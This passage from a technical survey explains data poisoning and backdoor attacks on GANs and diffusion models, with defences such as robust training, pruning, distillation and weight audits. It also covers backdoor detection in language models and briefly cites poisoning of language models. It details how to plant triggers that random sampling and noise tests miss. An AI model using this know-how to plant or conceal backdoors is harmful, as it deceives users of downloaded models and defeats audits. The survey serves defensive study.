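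They also compared the server's defence, now named FedDetect, with three alternatives. They used LPIPS, which measures how different two images look to a neural network (lower is better). On X-rays, the average was about 0.40 without an attack and 0.41 with FedDetect. It was 0.64 with retraining the finished generator on clean images, 0.65 with flipping or rotating the training images, and 0.79 with a robust form of averaging. That form of averaging relies on honest and malicious updates pointing in opposite directions, but they may not when the malicious hospital follows the training procedure correctly and only its images are bad.

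FedDetect also made the GAN's images useful again for training classifiers. A classifier trained on 500 real skin images of each type reached 73% accuracy, and adding synthetic images from the defended GAN raised this to 80%. Adding images from the undefended GAN lowered accuracy when the classifier had more than about 200 real images per type.

These results assume that fewer than half the hospitals are malicious and that trusted hardware or software forces all of them to report their true losses. Without that guarantee, a malicious hospital could send a normal-looking loss and avoid detection. The simulations also had only four participants, so the server had to identify the outlier among four losses.

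### Poison that the overall score misses

An attacker who wants to avoid notice can leave the images unchanged and alter the labels. Shah and Ghosh (2026), in *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs*, simulated 50 participants training a conditional GAN together. On CIFAR-10, malicious participants relabelled all their cats as dogs and counted these images five times in training. If α is the share of malicious participants, p the share of cats they relabel, r the extra weight, and Π_cat and Π_dog the shares of cats and dogs in the data, then the contaminated share of the "dog" class is

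$$\beta = \frac{\alpha\, p\, r\, \Pi_{\text{cat}}}{\Pi_{\text{dog}} + \alpha\, p\, r\, \Pi_{\text{cat}}}$$

With five malicious participants, α is 0.1. Because p = 1, r = 5, and each class makes up a tenth of the data, β is 0.05/0.15, or one third. The attackers have mislabelled about 1% of the images, but a third of what the GAN learns about dogs comes from images of cats.

FID for the dog class rose from 58.4 to 84.1, while the overall FID rose only from 52.6 to 52.9. Most of this difference arises because a generator that draws cats when a user asks for dogs still produces realistic animals, so the attack changes the whole collection of images much less than the match between images and labels. Even when all 50 participants were malicious, the overall FID reached only 56.0.

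Shah and Ghosh also give a theoretical reason why the attack should be hard to detect. For small β, the KL divergence from cats to the contaminated dog class falls roughly in proportion to β, while the contaminated class's divergence from true dogs grows only with β². For example, suppose a feature occurs in 80% of cats and 20% of dogs. At β = 0.1, it occurs in 26% of the contaminated class. The KL divergence from cats to this class falls by 0.19, while the divergence from true dogs is only 0.01.

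Shah and Ghosh's measurements do not fit this prediction well. On CIFAR-10, the estimated divergence from true dogs jumped from 0.5 to 47 as β went from 0 to one third, then rose only to 60 at two thirds. Quadratic growth would have quadrupled it over that second step. The attack may therefore be easier to detect than the theory suggests. One FID per class would reveal the damage, which takes ten scores for CIFAR-10 instead of the 90 ordered pairs of classes that Shah and Ghosh, who did not test any defence, argue a defender would have to check. The harder problem is that a server in federated learning usually has no real images to compare with.

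*Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) describes an attack that changes only how often two features occur together, leaving the labels and the frequency of each feature unchanged. For instance, the attacker replaces some pictures of people with open mouths and no lipstick with pictures of people with open mouths and lipstick. The attacker also replaces an equal number of pictures of people with closed mouths and lipstick with pictures of people with closed mouths and no lipstick. Open mouths and lipstick are each as common as before, but they now occur together more often.

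If each feature occurs in half the images and the two are independent, replacing 10% of the images, half from each of the two groups, raises the correlation from 0 to 0.2. Mohus and colleagues trained a StyleGAN variant on celebrity faces at 64 × 64 pixels, with ten separate runs for each condition. At full strength, the attack raised the correlation between open mouths and lipstick in the generated faces from 0.13 to 0.48. In tests that varied the attacker's share of the data in steps of 5%, the shift became statistically significant above 10%.

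FID hardly changed, but Mohus and colleagues calculated it by comparing each generator's images with its own training set, so the poisoned generator was compared with poisoned data. Most owners would calculate it the same way, since they would not know which images to leave out.

Few researchers have tested poisoning on larger GANs, even in 2025 and 2026. Shah and Ghosh used smaller photographs than Mohus and colleagues did. *VAGUEGAN* (2025) tests poisoned shares from 5% to 30% at 128 × 128 pixels, but trains on a single image and synthetic variations of it. The GANs in these tests are all far smaller than those with billions of parameters that now produce video. A percentage may not be the right measure for some attacks at that scale. Mohus and colleagues cite research in which roughly 250 poisoned documents were enough to manipulate a language model, regardless of the size of the model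 or its training set.

### Learning clean images from corrupted data

Rudavskyy and Miri suggest that their attack often failed because GANs have some innate resilience to noisy data. They cite two papers from 2018, but both describe special methods that an ordinary GAN does not use to handle noisy data.

One is AmbientGAN, from Bora, Price and Dimakis (2018), in *AMBIENTGAN*. It learns to generate complete images from a dataset that contains only damaged ones. During training, the software damages every generated image in the same way before the discriminator sees it:

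$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{y}[\log D(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{z,\,\Theta}\left[\log\big(1 - D(f_\Theta(G(z)))\big)\right]$$

Here y is a damaged real image, and f_Θ is a random form of damage, such as blanking out pixels. The discriminator compares damaged real images with damaged fakes, so the generator does best by producing images that, once damaged, look like the damaged real ones.

This works if only one distribution of clean images could have led to the damaged data. Suppose the process turns each pixel black with probability 0.95. A pixel that is white in 40% of the clean images will be white in 2% of the damaged ones. Nobody can tell from a single black pixel whether it was originally white, but the generator can match the 2% only by making that pixel white 40% of the time. Bora and colleagues prove that the clean distribution can be recovered in this case and for blurred images with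 added noise. They trained a GAN on faces with 95% of the pixels blanked, and it produced better faces than one trained on images repaired by blurring. Across their experiments, AmbientGAN's Inception Scores were two to four times those of the baselines.

The method requires knowing how the data was corrupted, which an attacker will not reveal. A defender who did know the poison's distribution and its share q of the training data could use the same approach by replacing a share q of the generated images with poison before passing them to the discriminator. The generator would then match the training data only by making clean images.

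Thekumparampil, Khetan and colleagues say in *Robustness of Conditional GANs to Noisy Labels* (2018) that ordinary training on wrong labels leads a conditional GAN to produce poor images as well as images of the wrong class. *Label-Noise Robust Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) likewise explains that a GAN trained this way learns the wrong labels as if they were correct. If 3s and 7s are equally common and 20% of each carry the other's label, a user who asks for a 3 will get a 7 one time in five.

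Thekumparampil and colleagues' remedy, RCGAN, corrupts the labels of the generated images at the same rate as the training labels. When the generator is given the label 3, RCGAN changes the label to 7 in 20% of cases before passing the image and label to the discriminator. The pairs then match the training data only if the generator draws a 3 every time. A second version, RCGAN-U, learns the error rates during training instead of being given them. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, both versions consistently did better than the baselines, and RCGAN-U came close to RCGAN.

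Shah and Ghosh's attack fits this kind of noise model, because it labels cats as dogs at a fixed rate. RCGAN might undo it if the participants knew the rate, or could learn it as RCGAN-U does. But the attackers also give their mislabelled images extra weight, and they could change the rate from round to round.

### Discarding outliers, and rare images with them

A defender who knows nothing about the poison can still look for images that don't fit the rest. Balaji, Chellappa and Feizi built this idea into the Wasserstein GAN in *Robust Optimal Transport with Applications in Generative Modeling and Domain Adaptation* (2020). The ordinary Wasserstein distance includes every training image, so a few distant ones can dominate it. If 95% of the images are at a distance of 1 from the generator's output and 5% are at a distance of 100, the Wasserstein distance is 0.95 + 5 = 5.95, and the outliers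 account for 84% of it.

Their robust version gives every real image a weight W(x), calculated by a third network:

$$\min_{W,\,G} \max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}[W(x)D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z}[D(G(z))]$$

The weights must average 1, and their variance, the average of (W − 1)², may not exceed 2ρ. D must also satisfy the usual Lipschitz constraint. The weight network is trained to minimize the objective, so it lowers the weight of real images with high critic scores, which tend to be unlike anything the generator makes.

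The value of ρ decides how much data the method can ignore. To remove a share γ completely, it must set those weights to 0 and raise all the others to 1/(1 − γ). The spread is then

$$\gamma \cdot 1^2 + (1-\gamma)\left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)^2 = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

When the share of outliers, γ, is known, Balaji and colleagues recommend setting ρ to γ/(2(1 − γ)), which is about 0.026 for 5% outliers. They prove that the robust distance is then no larger than the ordinary distance between the generated images and the clean data, however far away the outliers are.

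Balaji and colleagues mixed handwritten digits or random noise into CIFAR-10. The ordinary Wasserstein GAN learned to produce digits as well as photographs, and its FID got worse as the share of outliers grew. The robust version did not learn to produce digits, and its FID stayed steady. Its weight network gave low weights to the outliers and high weights to the photographs.

The weights reflect how difficult an image is to generate, not whether it is genuine. Suppose a collection of skin photographs contains no poison, but 5% of it shows a rare cancer that the generator has not yet learned to generate. If the defender has set ρ for 5% outliers, the method can reduce the weight of all the cancer images to zero within its limit. The generator then gets no training signal from them, so they remain difficult and their weights stay low. The CIFAR-10 tests do not show how often this would happen,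 because digits and noise differ from ordinary photographs much more than a rare cancer differs from other skin lesions.

An attacker could also exploit this by choosing poison that is easy to generate. Early-epoch decoys start as images that a barely trained generator can make, although the PGD perturbation may make them harder to reproduce. If they are still easier to generate than images of the rare cancer, the method will keep the decoys and discard the genuine cancer images.

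## What can a hostile input or a hidden backdoor make a trained generator produce?

An attacker can make a trained generator produce images quite unlike its training data by carefully choosing its latent vector or by altering its weights to plant a backdoor. Choosing the vector works on many generators that nobody has tampered with, but it gives an imperfect copy of the image the attacker wants. A backdoor can give a nearly exact copy, and ordinary use of the generator will almost never reveal the backdoor.

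### Searching an honest generator

Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi (2019), in *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models*, searched for latent vectors that make an untampered generator draw foreign pictures. They kept the generator's weights fixed, chose a target picture t and started from a random latent vector z. Gradient descent then adjusted z to reduce

$$L(z) = \frac{1}{N}\,\|t - G(z)\|^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \omega_i \left(\mu_i - \tilde{\mu}_i(z)\right)^2$$

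The first term is the mean squared error between the target and the generated picture over all N pixel values. The sum penalizes z for departing from ordinary noise. The i-th moment μ_i is the average of the i-th power of a value drawn from the distribution from which latent values are normally drawn, μ̃_i(z) is the same average over the values in z, and ω_i is a weight. For a standard normal distribution, the first four moments are 0, 1, 0 and 3. A vector whose values average 0.5 is therefore penalized, as is one with a few huge values, mainly because they raise its fourth moment.

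Pasquini and colleagues trained DCGANs on three sets of 32 × 32 images: CIFAR-10, photographs of house numbers, and handwritten digits on randomly coloured backgrounds. As targets they took 128 pictures from four other collections, including celebrity faces and handwritten characters from many alphabets. With normally distributed latent values and pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, the average errors were:

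| Training data | 100 latent values | 256 latent values | 512 latent values |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0106 | 0.0051 | 0.0037 |
| House numbers | 0.0186 | 0.0114 | 0.0095 |
| Coloured digits | 0.0631 | 0.0529 | 0.0437 |

These are squared errors, so 0.0106 means that a typical pixel value misses its target by about 10% of the full brightness range, and 0.0037 means about 6%. A longer latent vector helps because a 32 × 32 colour picture has 3,072 values, and a vector of only 100 numbers gives little control over individual values.

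The attack also seems to work less well when the training images have little variety. The search failed on the coloured-digit generators, whose training images had the least variety by Pasquini and colleagues' entropy measure. They found a close relation between this measure and the error, but with only three datasets. Even when the defender chose the class and the attacker could change only z, the search found a vector for every target with the CIFAR-10 and house-number generators, although the error on CIFAR-10 with 512 latent values rose from 0.0037 to 0.0091.

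Pasquini and colleagues found that GANs built on the ResNet architecture had inherent difficulty producing images from outside their training domain, even after training on CIFAR-10. They suspect the architecture is the cause but did not test why.

The attack also exposes a weakness in filters like Defense-GAN, which rely on a clean generator being unable to produce a poisoned image. This is more likely to hold for a generator of digits than for one that has a long latent vector and was trained on varied photographs.

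### What the attacker needs

The search follows the gradient of the picture with respect to z, so it requires white-box access. Pasquini and colleagues argue that such access is realistic, because many web applications run the generator on the user's device to reduce server load, and others use a public pre-trained model.

The attack does harm only if the offensive picture appears to come from somebody else's service, since anyone with a generator on their own computer could make such a picture more easily with an image editor. Pasquini and colleagues compare the attack to cross-site scripting, in which an attacker makes a trusted website display the attacker's content. The service has to accept a latent vector from the user, directly or indirectly, and then store or share the result. A service that draws the latent vector itself and keeps it on the server is not open to this attack.

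An attacker without the weights would have to estimate the gradient from the pictures the generator returns. Changing 100 latent values one at a time takes 100 requests per step, so a search of 1,000 steps would need about 100,000 requests. Running the search on a substitute generator is unlikely to help, because two separately trained generators produce unrelated pictures from the same z. Pasquini and colleagues left black-box attacks to later research.

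### Passing for ordinary noise

A service might test each latent vector before using it. Pasquini and colleagues used the Anderson-Darling test, which compares the distribution of the vector's values with the expected one and gives extra weight to the extremes. They set it to reject 5% of legitimate vectors. Every forged vector passed in 27 of 30 set-ups, and 99% passed in the other three. The penalty used to make forged vectors pass raised the error on CIFAR-10 from 0.0089 to 0.0106 with 100 latent values, and from 0.0027 to 0.0037 with 512.

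The test checks the values in z but ignores their order, so a vector can pass even if chance is unlikely to produce it. Shuffling the values changes the picture the generator produces but not the test result. Similarly, fifty heads followed by fifty tails would pass a test for the right number of heads, yet a fair coin produces that exact sequence only once in about 10³⁰ attempts.

Any particular vector that leads to an ordinary picture is as improbable as one that leads to a foreign picture. Random sampling hardly ever produces foreign pictures because very few vectors lead to them, compared with the vast number that lead to ordinary ones.

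The forged vectors also passed too often. Genuine vectors would fail one time in twenty, so the chance that 128 would all pass is about 0.14%. A service that receives many vectors from one user could treat an unbroken run of passes as a warning.

Levecque, Noirault and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Pooled Latent-Space Steganalysis Applied to Generative Steganography, with a Fix*, used a related clue to detect secret messages hidden in the latent vectors of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model. The individual values in these vectors looked normal, but every vector had a length of exactly 128, while the lengths of ordinary vectors vary slightly. Levecque and colleagues had to recover the vectors from finished images, which added noise. Their error rate was 48.4% for a single image, hardly better than guessing, and 34.0% for batches of 100.

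This noise is absent when a service receives z directly. If the moment penalty held the average square of 100 latent values at exactly 1, every forged vector would have a length of exactly 10, while the lengths of honest vectors have a standard deviation of about 0.7. But an attacker can vary the length. When Levecque and colleagues gave each forged vector a random length from the correct distribution, their detector did no better than chance.

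### Two aims that data poisoning cannot reconcile

Someone who supplies a generator can build in a backdoor that makes it produce a chosen picture, instead of searching for latent vectors that already work. Rawat and colleagues describe two aims for such a backdoor. *Fidelity* means that the generator produces the target when it receives the trigger, a latent vector or set of vectors that the attacker chooses. *Stealth* means that it produces ordinary pictures from ordinary noise.

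Adding copies of the target to the training data fails because nothing links them to the trigger. An ideal generator outputs the target as often as it appears in the training data, so if copies make up 10% of the data, the owner has a 95% chance of seeing the target within 29 samples. If the share is much smaller, the generator may not learn to generate the target well. Rawat and colleagues needed at least 10% for reasonable fidelity, and at that level stealth was poor and training was unstable.

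A crude alternative meets both aims perfectly. The attacker puts two generators in one file, along with a rule that uses the second only when z is a trigger. Anyone who examines the program's structure will see the extra branch, but a customer who can only send requests over the internet cannot, and testing the outputs will almost certainly not reveal it.

### BAAAN and its second discriminator

Salem, Sautter and colleagues (2020), in *BAAAN*, linked the target to the trigger by training the generator against two discriminators. D compares ordinary generated pictures with the real training data. D_b compares pictures made from triggered noise z_b with the target data. The generator maximises

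$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log D(G(z))\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log D_b(G(z_b))\right]$$

Each discriminator receives only its own kind of picture, so the generator can match both distributions without mixing them. This setup works much like a conditional GAN whose label is hidden in the noise.

The trigger was a value of −100 in the last position of the latent vector, where ordinary values rarely go beyond ±4. A network can easily detect such an extreme value. For example, a neuron in the first layer might multiply the last value by −0.1, subtract 5 and output zero whenever the result is negative. Values within the ordinary range give results between −5.4 and −4.6, so the neuron outputs zero. The trigger gives +5, which later layers can use to change the picture.

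Salem and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and celebrity faces. With ordinary noise, the backdoored generators' FIDs were 4.4, 8.7 and 5.5, ranging from 0.8% worse to about 2% better than those of untampered GANs. With the trigger, the generators produced only digits from 0 to 4, only cars, birds and planes, or only women's faces. In a further test, the trigger made a CIFAR-10 generator produce handwritten digits. Its photographs had an FID 1.6% worse than an untampered generator's, and its digits had an FID of 4.6, about 3.4% worse than an ordinary digit GAN's.

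A backdoor with a target like women's faces is hard to notice even when it is active, because each image looks normal and only the mix of images is wrong. That skewed mix could bias a classifier trained on the images.

The attack works only if the attacker runs the whole GAN training with the original data and whoever uses the backdoor can put −100 into the noise. A range check on the latent values would block this trigger, but Salem and colleagues note that other triggers can also work.

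### Tampering with a finished generator

Rawat and colleagues removed the need for the training data. Their general loss adds the two aims together, with λ setting the balance:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_z\,\|G^*(z) - G(z)\|^2}_{\text{stealth}} + \lambda\,\underbrace{\|G^*(z_{\text{trigger}}) - x_{\text{target}}\|^2}_{\text{fidelity}}$$

G is a clean generator that the attacker has downloaded, and G* is the tampered copy. The stealth term trains G* to produce the same image as G from the same ordinary noise. Because G can produce unlimited examples, the attacker doesn't need any real images or a discriminator. On small GANs, the attack was effective with any λ between 1 and 100.

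They tested three attacks:

- **TrAIL** trains a generator from scratch, with the usual GAN loss as its stealth term. Like BAAAN, it needs the original data.
- **ReD** starts from the honest generator's weights and retrains them with the loss above. The network's structure doesn't change.
- **ReX** freezes the honest weights and adds new units beside them, training only the additions.

The trigger was usually a randomly drawn latent vector, so unlike BAAAN's −100 it would normally pass a test for ordinary noise. The target was a cartoon of a devil's face. For DCGANs trained on CIFAR-10, the results were as follows (distances are squared differences from the target, added up over the pixels):

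| Generator | FID | Distance with the trigger | Closest of 1 million samples | Closest found by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untampered | 51.4 | – | 1,078 | 263 |
| BAAAN | 54.3 | 1.02 | 337 | 0.22 |
| TrAIL | 53.6 | 2.26 | 857 | 0.51 |
| ReD | 51.5 | 0.003 | 1,069 | 0.002 |
| ReX | 51.6 | 0.003 | 1,078 | 363 |

All four attacks reproduced the devil's face almost exactly, while ReD and ReX hardly changed the FID. On handwritten digits, BAAAN raised the FID from 7.7 to 9.7, and the other three attacks left it between 7.0 and 7.9. ReD and ReX also worked better with unusual triggers. With a trigger of all zeros, TrAIL raised the digit generator's FID to 278, while ReD and ReX kept it at about 7.

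The target can also be a collection of images. In one test, any vector whose first 50 values were zero triggered a generator of handwritten digits to produce clothing on a white background. The clothing images had an FID of 0.97 with ReD and 3.67 with ReX, compared with 0.41 for a generator trained only on clothing.

The largest test used StyleGAN, which turns the latent vector z into 512 intermediate numbers and copies them to 18 places in the part of the network that draws the face. Rawat and colleagues found a separate set of numbers for each place that together made this part draw a rough stop sign. StyleGAN could therefore already draw the sign, and the attack only had to connect it to a trigger. The researchers did this by replacing the copying step with a trainable layer that sends the stop-sign numbers when z is the trigger and the usual numbers otherwise.

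The stop sign had visible flaws, but ordinary faces changed by only about 2% per pixel on average. The attack took less than a day on one graphics processor, a small fraction of StyleGAN's training time. It added 4.7 million weights, about 18% of the original total. Rawat and colleagues thought this would not raise immediate suspicion, although anyone comparing the file with StyleGAN's published design would find the extra layer.

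### Why sampling misses the trigger

The obvious check is to generate many pictures and look for odd ones. If each random latent vector has a probability p of revealing the backdoor, then the chance of at least one hit in n samples is

$$1 - (1-p)^n \approx np \quad \text{when } np \text{ is small}$$

If each sample has probability p of being the target, about 3/p samples give a 95% chance of drawing it at least once. The poisoned generator that produces its target one time in ten therefore needs only about 30 samples.

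Rawat and colleagues illustrate the problem for a backdoor with a trigger that responds very broadly. Suppose a generator takes 100 latent values and reveals its target whenever all of them are positive. Each value is positive half the time, so

$$p = 2^{-100} \approx 8 \times 10^{-31}$$

The probability that a million sampled pictures would include the target is about 8 × 10⁻²⁵. At a million pictures per second, reaching a 95% chance of finding it would take more than 10¹⁷ years.

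A backdoor that responds to a narrower range of inputs is even less likely to be activated by chance. If each of the 100 values must come within 0.5 of a typical trigger's value, p falls to roughly 10⁻⁶². For BAAAN, the chance that a standard normal value is −100 or lower is about 10⁻²¹⁷⁴. Even if a last value of −6 or lower were enough to activate the backdoor, that would happen only about once in a billion samples.

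Rawat and colleagues prove that the probability of randomly sampling a strange output cannot be exactly zero if the trigger lies among ordinary latent vectors and the target differs clearly from ordinary pictures. A neural network's output changes continuously, so vectors very close to the trigger must also produce something strange. But this region can be tiny if the output changes steeply around the trigger, so a large Lipschitz constant there helps the attacker hide the trigger.

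Their experiments agree with the calculation. Among a million samples from each generator, none resembled the devil's face. For ReD and ReX, the closest sample was about as far from the target as the closest sample from a generator without a backdoor. Samples from BAAAN and TrAIL came closer to the target on CIFAR-10, which suggests that some of it had leaked into ordinary output, but not enough for a person to recognise.

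An attacker who controls the random seed can work out which latent vector the victim's software will draw for, say, the 5,000th picture and make that vector the trigger, rather than relying on the software to draw the trigger by chance.

### Searching for the target and inspecting the weights

A defender can also use gradient descent to search for a latent vector that produces a suspicious picture, much as Pasquini and colleagues did with honest generators. As the last column of the table shows, this search recovered the devil's face almost perfectly from BAAAN, TrAIL and ReD. On the honest generator it got no closer than 263, so a defender could easily tell that generator from the other three.

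This success depended on having the exact target image to search for. A defender who doesn't know whether the hidden picture is a devil, a stop sign or a real person's face has a much harder task. Some untampered generators can also produce a fair copy of a picture unlike their training data, so finding a copy proves tampering only if it is far better than an untampered generator could produce.

The search failed on ReX in both the digit and CIFAR-10 DCGANs, even though both could produce the target. Rawat and colleagues suspect that the separation between old and new units left almost no gradient leading to the trigger. Searching for vectors that strongly activated the added units worked better, but a defender would first have to know which units had been added. On a variational autoencoder, a different kind of generator with about a tenth as many weights, the ordinary search found ReX as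 well.

Inspecting the weights worked best in cases where searching for the target failed. In the small GANs, ReX leaves blocks of zeros in the weight matrices because the added units do not connect to the original ones in the middle layers, but ReD leaves no such pattern. In the StyleGAN attack, the weights of the new layer also looked normal, and Rawat and colleagues concluded that only a search for the target could expose the backdoor. They recommend combining several checks because no single one caught every attack.

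### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can also try to damage any backdoor while leaving ordinary pictures intact. Rawat and colleagues tested pruning on the digit generators. They recorded the first layer's outputs over 10,000 ordinary samples and switched off the least active half. Ordinary digits changed little. The ReX generator went back to drawing a digit instead of the devil's face, the TrAIL and ReD generators produced distorted images, and BAAAN's backdoor survived almost unchanged.

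Distillation did better against BAAAN. It trains a new generator to copy the pictures that the suspect one makes from ordinary noise. The new generator never receives the trigger, so its training doesn't teach it to produce the target. The squared distance between the triggered output and the devil's face rose from 0.14 to 1,418 for BAAAN and from 0.008 to 2,304 for ReD. However, distillation also changed ordinary digits by an average squared distance of 12 to 24, far more than the 0.11 that ReD itself had caused.

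Rawat and colleagues also suggest training the suspect generator further to reproduce its own ordinary output, in the hope that it forgets the trigger. This would not work if the loss contained nothing else, because the generator already matches its own output, so the loss starts at zero and gives no gradient. Something else, such as pruning or added noise, would have to change the generator first.

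Neither pruning nor distillation has been demonstrated on StyleGAN. Distilling a model with 26 million weights may also require more computing power than someone who downloads a finished generator has.

### Checking downloaded models in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on checking image generators has focused on diffusion models. *BackdoorDM* (2025) provides the first comprehensive benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences for these models. Many of these backdoors are also triggered through the starting noise, but the trigger is typically a pattern that works when added to any noise, rather than one particular vector.

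A defender can therefore search for the pattern. Truong and Le (2025), in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, try to reconstruct it from two clues. A tampered model gradually removes the pattern over its denoising steps, and it turns different noises carrying the pattern into the same picture. They report near-perfect detection, including for complex patterns on which two earlier detectors, Elijah and TERD, did badly. Attackers can use the same reconstruction to strengthen a backdoor, raising its success rate to nearly 100% with a tenth to a twentieth of the training.

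A GAN has no denoising steps, so the clue based on gradual removal does not apply. The other clue might work against the version of BAAAN that produces a single image. A defender could search for a change to z that makes many latent vectors produce the same picture. This search would not expose triggers like those Rawat and colleagues used for the devil's face, because the attacker fixes all 100 values of z and leaves no pattern to add to other noise.

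A defender can also watch a model while it runs. *Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares a diffusion model's noise predictions at neighbouring steps, which differ unusually sharply when a trigger is active. The detector needs 500 clean examples but no access to the weights. Its average accuracy across five attacks was 86.1%, compared with 75.1% for the next best method. Accuracy was only 74.4% on EvilEdit, which plants a backdoor by editing a few weights without any training. The detector recognises a trigger only while it is in use, so it cannot show that a newly downloaded model has no backdoor. It also does not work on a one-step GAN, which has no neighbouring steps to compare.

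Checks that read the weights directly have advanced most clearly for language models. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors by rewriting fewer than ten neurons that normally do almost nothing. A detector built by AI agents flagged 91.4% of the tampered models without a clean copy for comparison, but it also flagged 9.7% of untampered ones. If 10 out of 10,000 downloaded models had a backdoor, it would catch about 9 of them and wrongly flag about 969 others. Zeng and colleagues recommend auditing weights before deployment, as developers do with program code, and treating a passed audit as evidence, not a guarantee.

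Finding a backdoor is easier with a trusted copy of the original model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a way to read part of a hidden trigger phrase from a fine-tuned language model's weights, using the base model as a reference and without running the fine-tuned model. The method often ranks one of the phrase's tokens first among tens of thousands. But an attacker who knows about the method can suppress the signal it relies on during training without weakening the backdoor.

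A defender may be able to check a copy of a public generator by comparing it with the original file, without interpreting the weights. ReD and ReX both start from an honest model, so if the supplier claims to offer that model unchanged, any difference exposes the tampering. Digital signatures could automate this comparison, but *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, found that few suppliers sign their models and no standard integrity check works across platforms. Safer file formats can prevent a download from running malicious code when it loads, but they do not protect against a backdoor in the weights. Signatures do not help when the attacker trained and signed the generator, because there is no honest original to compare it with.

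## How does a slightly altered photograph spoil an image-translation GAN?

An image-translation GAN takes a picture and returns a changed version of it, such as a landscape photograph repainted in the style of Monet. Its generator receives a photograph x instead of a latent vector, and a faint perturbation to that photograph can visibly distort the translation. People may add the perturbation to prevent harm, such as strangers making fake versions of their portrait.

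Photographs and paintings rarely come in matching pairs. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park et al., 2017) introduced CycleGAN, which needs only a separate collection of each. When CycleGAN turns photographs into Monets, its discriminator checks whether the output looks like a Monet, but a Monet of a different scene would also pass. CycleGAN therefore trains a second generator to turn the paintings back into photographs, and penalises any difference between the original photograph and the reconstruction.

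Other systems make several kinds of edit with one generator, written G(x, c), where c is the requested change. StarGAN (Choi et al., 2017) can change a person's hair colour, apparent age or gender. GANimation (Pumarola et al., 2018) changes facial expressions.

### Pushing the output away from normal

Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff (2020), in *Disrupting Deepfakes*, look for the perturbation η that changes the translation most:

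$$\max_{\eta}\; L\big(G(x+\eta),\, G(x)\big) \quad \text{subject to } \|\eta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

L is the distance between the disturbed output and the normal one. They count an output as disrupted when L is at least 0.05, because distortions in their example images were very noticeable at or above that value. Their figures are consistent with L being the mean squared difference between pixel values on a scale from −1 to 1. On that scale, an ℓ∞ limit of ε = 0.05 allows each pixel value to change by up to about 6 of 255 brightness levels, while a disrupted output typically differs from the normal one by 29 levels or more.

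The number of steps matters a great deal, and a first-order calculation suggests why. Let J be the matrix ∂G/∂x, which describes how each output pixel responds to each input pixel. For small η, the distance is proportional to ‖Jη‖², so its gradient is proportional to JᵀJη. The gradient is zero at η = 0, so the search has to start from a slightly disturbed photograph. Each step then applies JᵀJ again, which strengthens the components of η that the generator amplifies most.

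Suppose the generator amplifies one direction tenfold and 10,000 others twofold, and the starting noise is spread evenly over them all. If we ignore the sign function, the strong direction accounts for 0.01% of the perturbation's squared length at the start, 6% after one multiplication and 98% after two. A single step may therefore reveal little of the weakness that a few more steps would.

Ruiz and colleagues compared FGSM with an iterated version that takes 20 steps of 0.01. They also included pix2pixHD, which turns a map of labelled regions into a street scene:

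| Translation GAN | ε | Disrupted by one step | Disrupted by 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | 0.05 | 100% | 100% |
| pix2pixHD | 0.05 | 96% | 100% |
| CycleGAN, horses and zebras | 0.05 | 21% | 100% |
| CycleGAN, photograph to Monet | 0.05 | 22% | 100% |
| GANimation | 0.05 | 0% | 34.9% |
| GANimation | 0.1 | 1.5% | 93.9% |

PGD also disrupted every output of the first three systems, and slightly fewer of GANimation's than the iterated FGSM did.

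An attack works better when it pushes the GAN's output away from the normal result than when it pushes it towards a specific wrong image. On StarGAN, the iterated attack reached a distance of 1.57 when it pushed away from the normal output, but only 0.69 when it pushed towards a white image and 0.34 towards a black one. Pushing away from the input photograph reached 1.44 and doesn't require computing the normal output first.

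### When the requested edit is unknown

Someone protecting a portrait does not know whether a stranger will add a smile or close the eyes. A perturbation computed for one edit may fail on another, and this was a particular problem with GANimation. Ruiz and colleagues tried two solutions. The joint attack adds up the distances for all possible edits at every step:

$$\max_{\eta}\; \sum_{c} L\big(G(x+\eta, c),\, G(x, c)\big) \quad \text{subject to } \|\eta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

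The iterative attack uses only one edit per step, moving to the next edit each time, which takes much less computation. With 80 steps of PGD at ε = 0.05, a perturbation made for the wrong edit disrupted 45.7% of GANimation's outputs, the joint attack 53.8%, and the iterative attack 75.6%. The iterative attack even beat a perturbation made for the correct edit, which disrupted 68.7%. Changing the edit at every step may keep the search from getting stuck, but the experiment did not test this.

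Ruiz and colleagues also tried to make GANimation return the photograph unchanged. Without an attack, the mean squared difference between its input and output was 0.0215. The joint attack reduced this to 0.000017, so the requested expression almost disappeared. Such an attack would be a complete success for the person in the photograph, but it would count as a failure under the usual definition, because cancelling an edit of 0.0215 moves the output by less than the required 0.05.

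### Why some systems are harder to disrupt

Ruiz and colleagues did not establish why GANimation resists better than the others. One plausible reason is its last layer. The rest of its generator closely follows CycleGAN's, as StarGAN's does, but GANimation produces a set of new colours C and an attention mask A, and blends the colours with the original photograph:

$$G(x) = (1-A)\cdot C + A\cdot x$$

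Where the mask A is close to 1, the output is almost a copy of the input. To first order, a perturbation η changes the output by (1 − A)ΔC + Aη + (x − C)ΔA. In those regions the first term is nearly zero and the second cannot exceed ε, so the attacker has to alter the mask to change the output by much more than ε. StarGAN lacks this protection because it redraws the whole picture.

The measure of success also makes GANimation look harder to disrupt. Suppose an edit affects 10% of the pixels and the rest move by only 0.05. For the average squared error over the whole picture to reach 0.05, the edited pixels would have to be wrong by about a third of the full brightness range. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) criticise the test for this reason in *CMUA-Watermark*. They show a face whose added glasses are clearly spoiled, although the test counts the attack as a failure. Their own measure averages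 only over pixels that the edit normally changes a lot.

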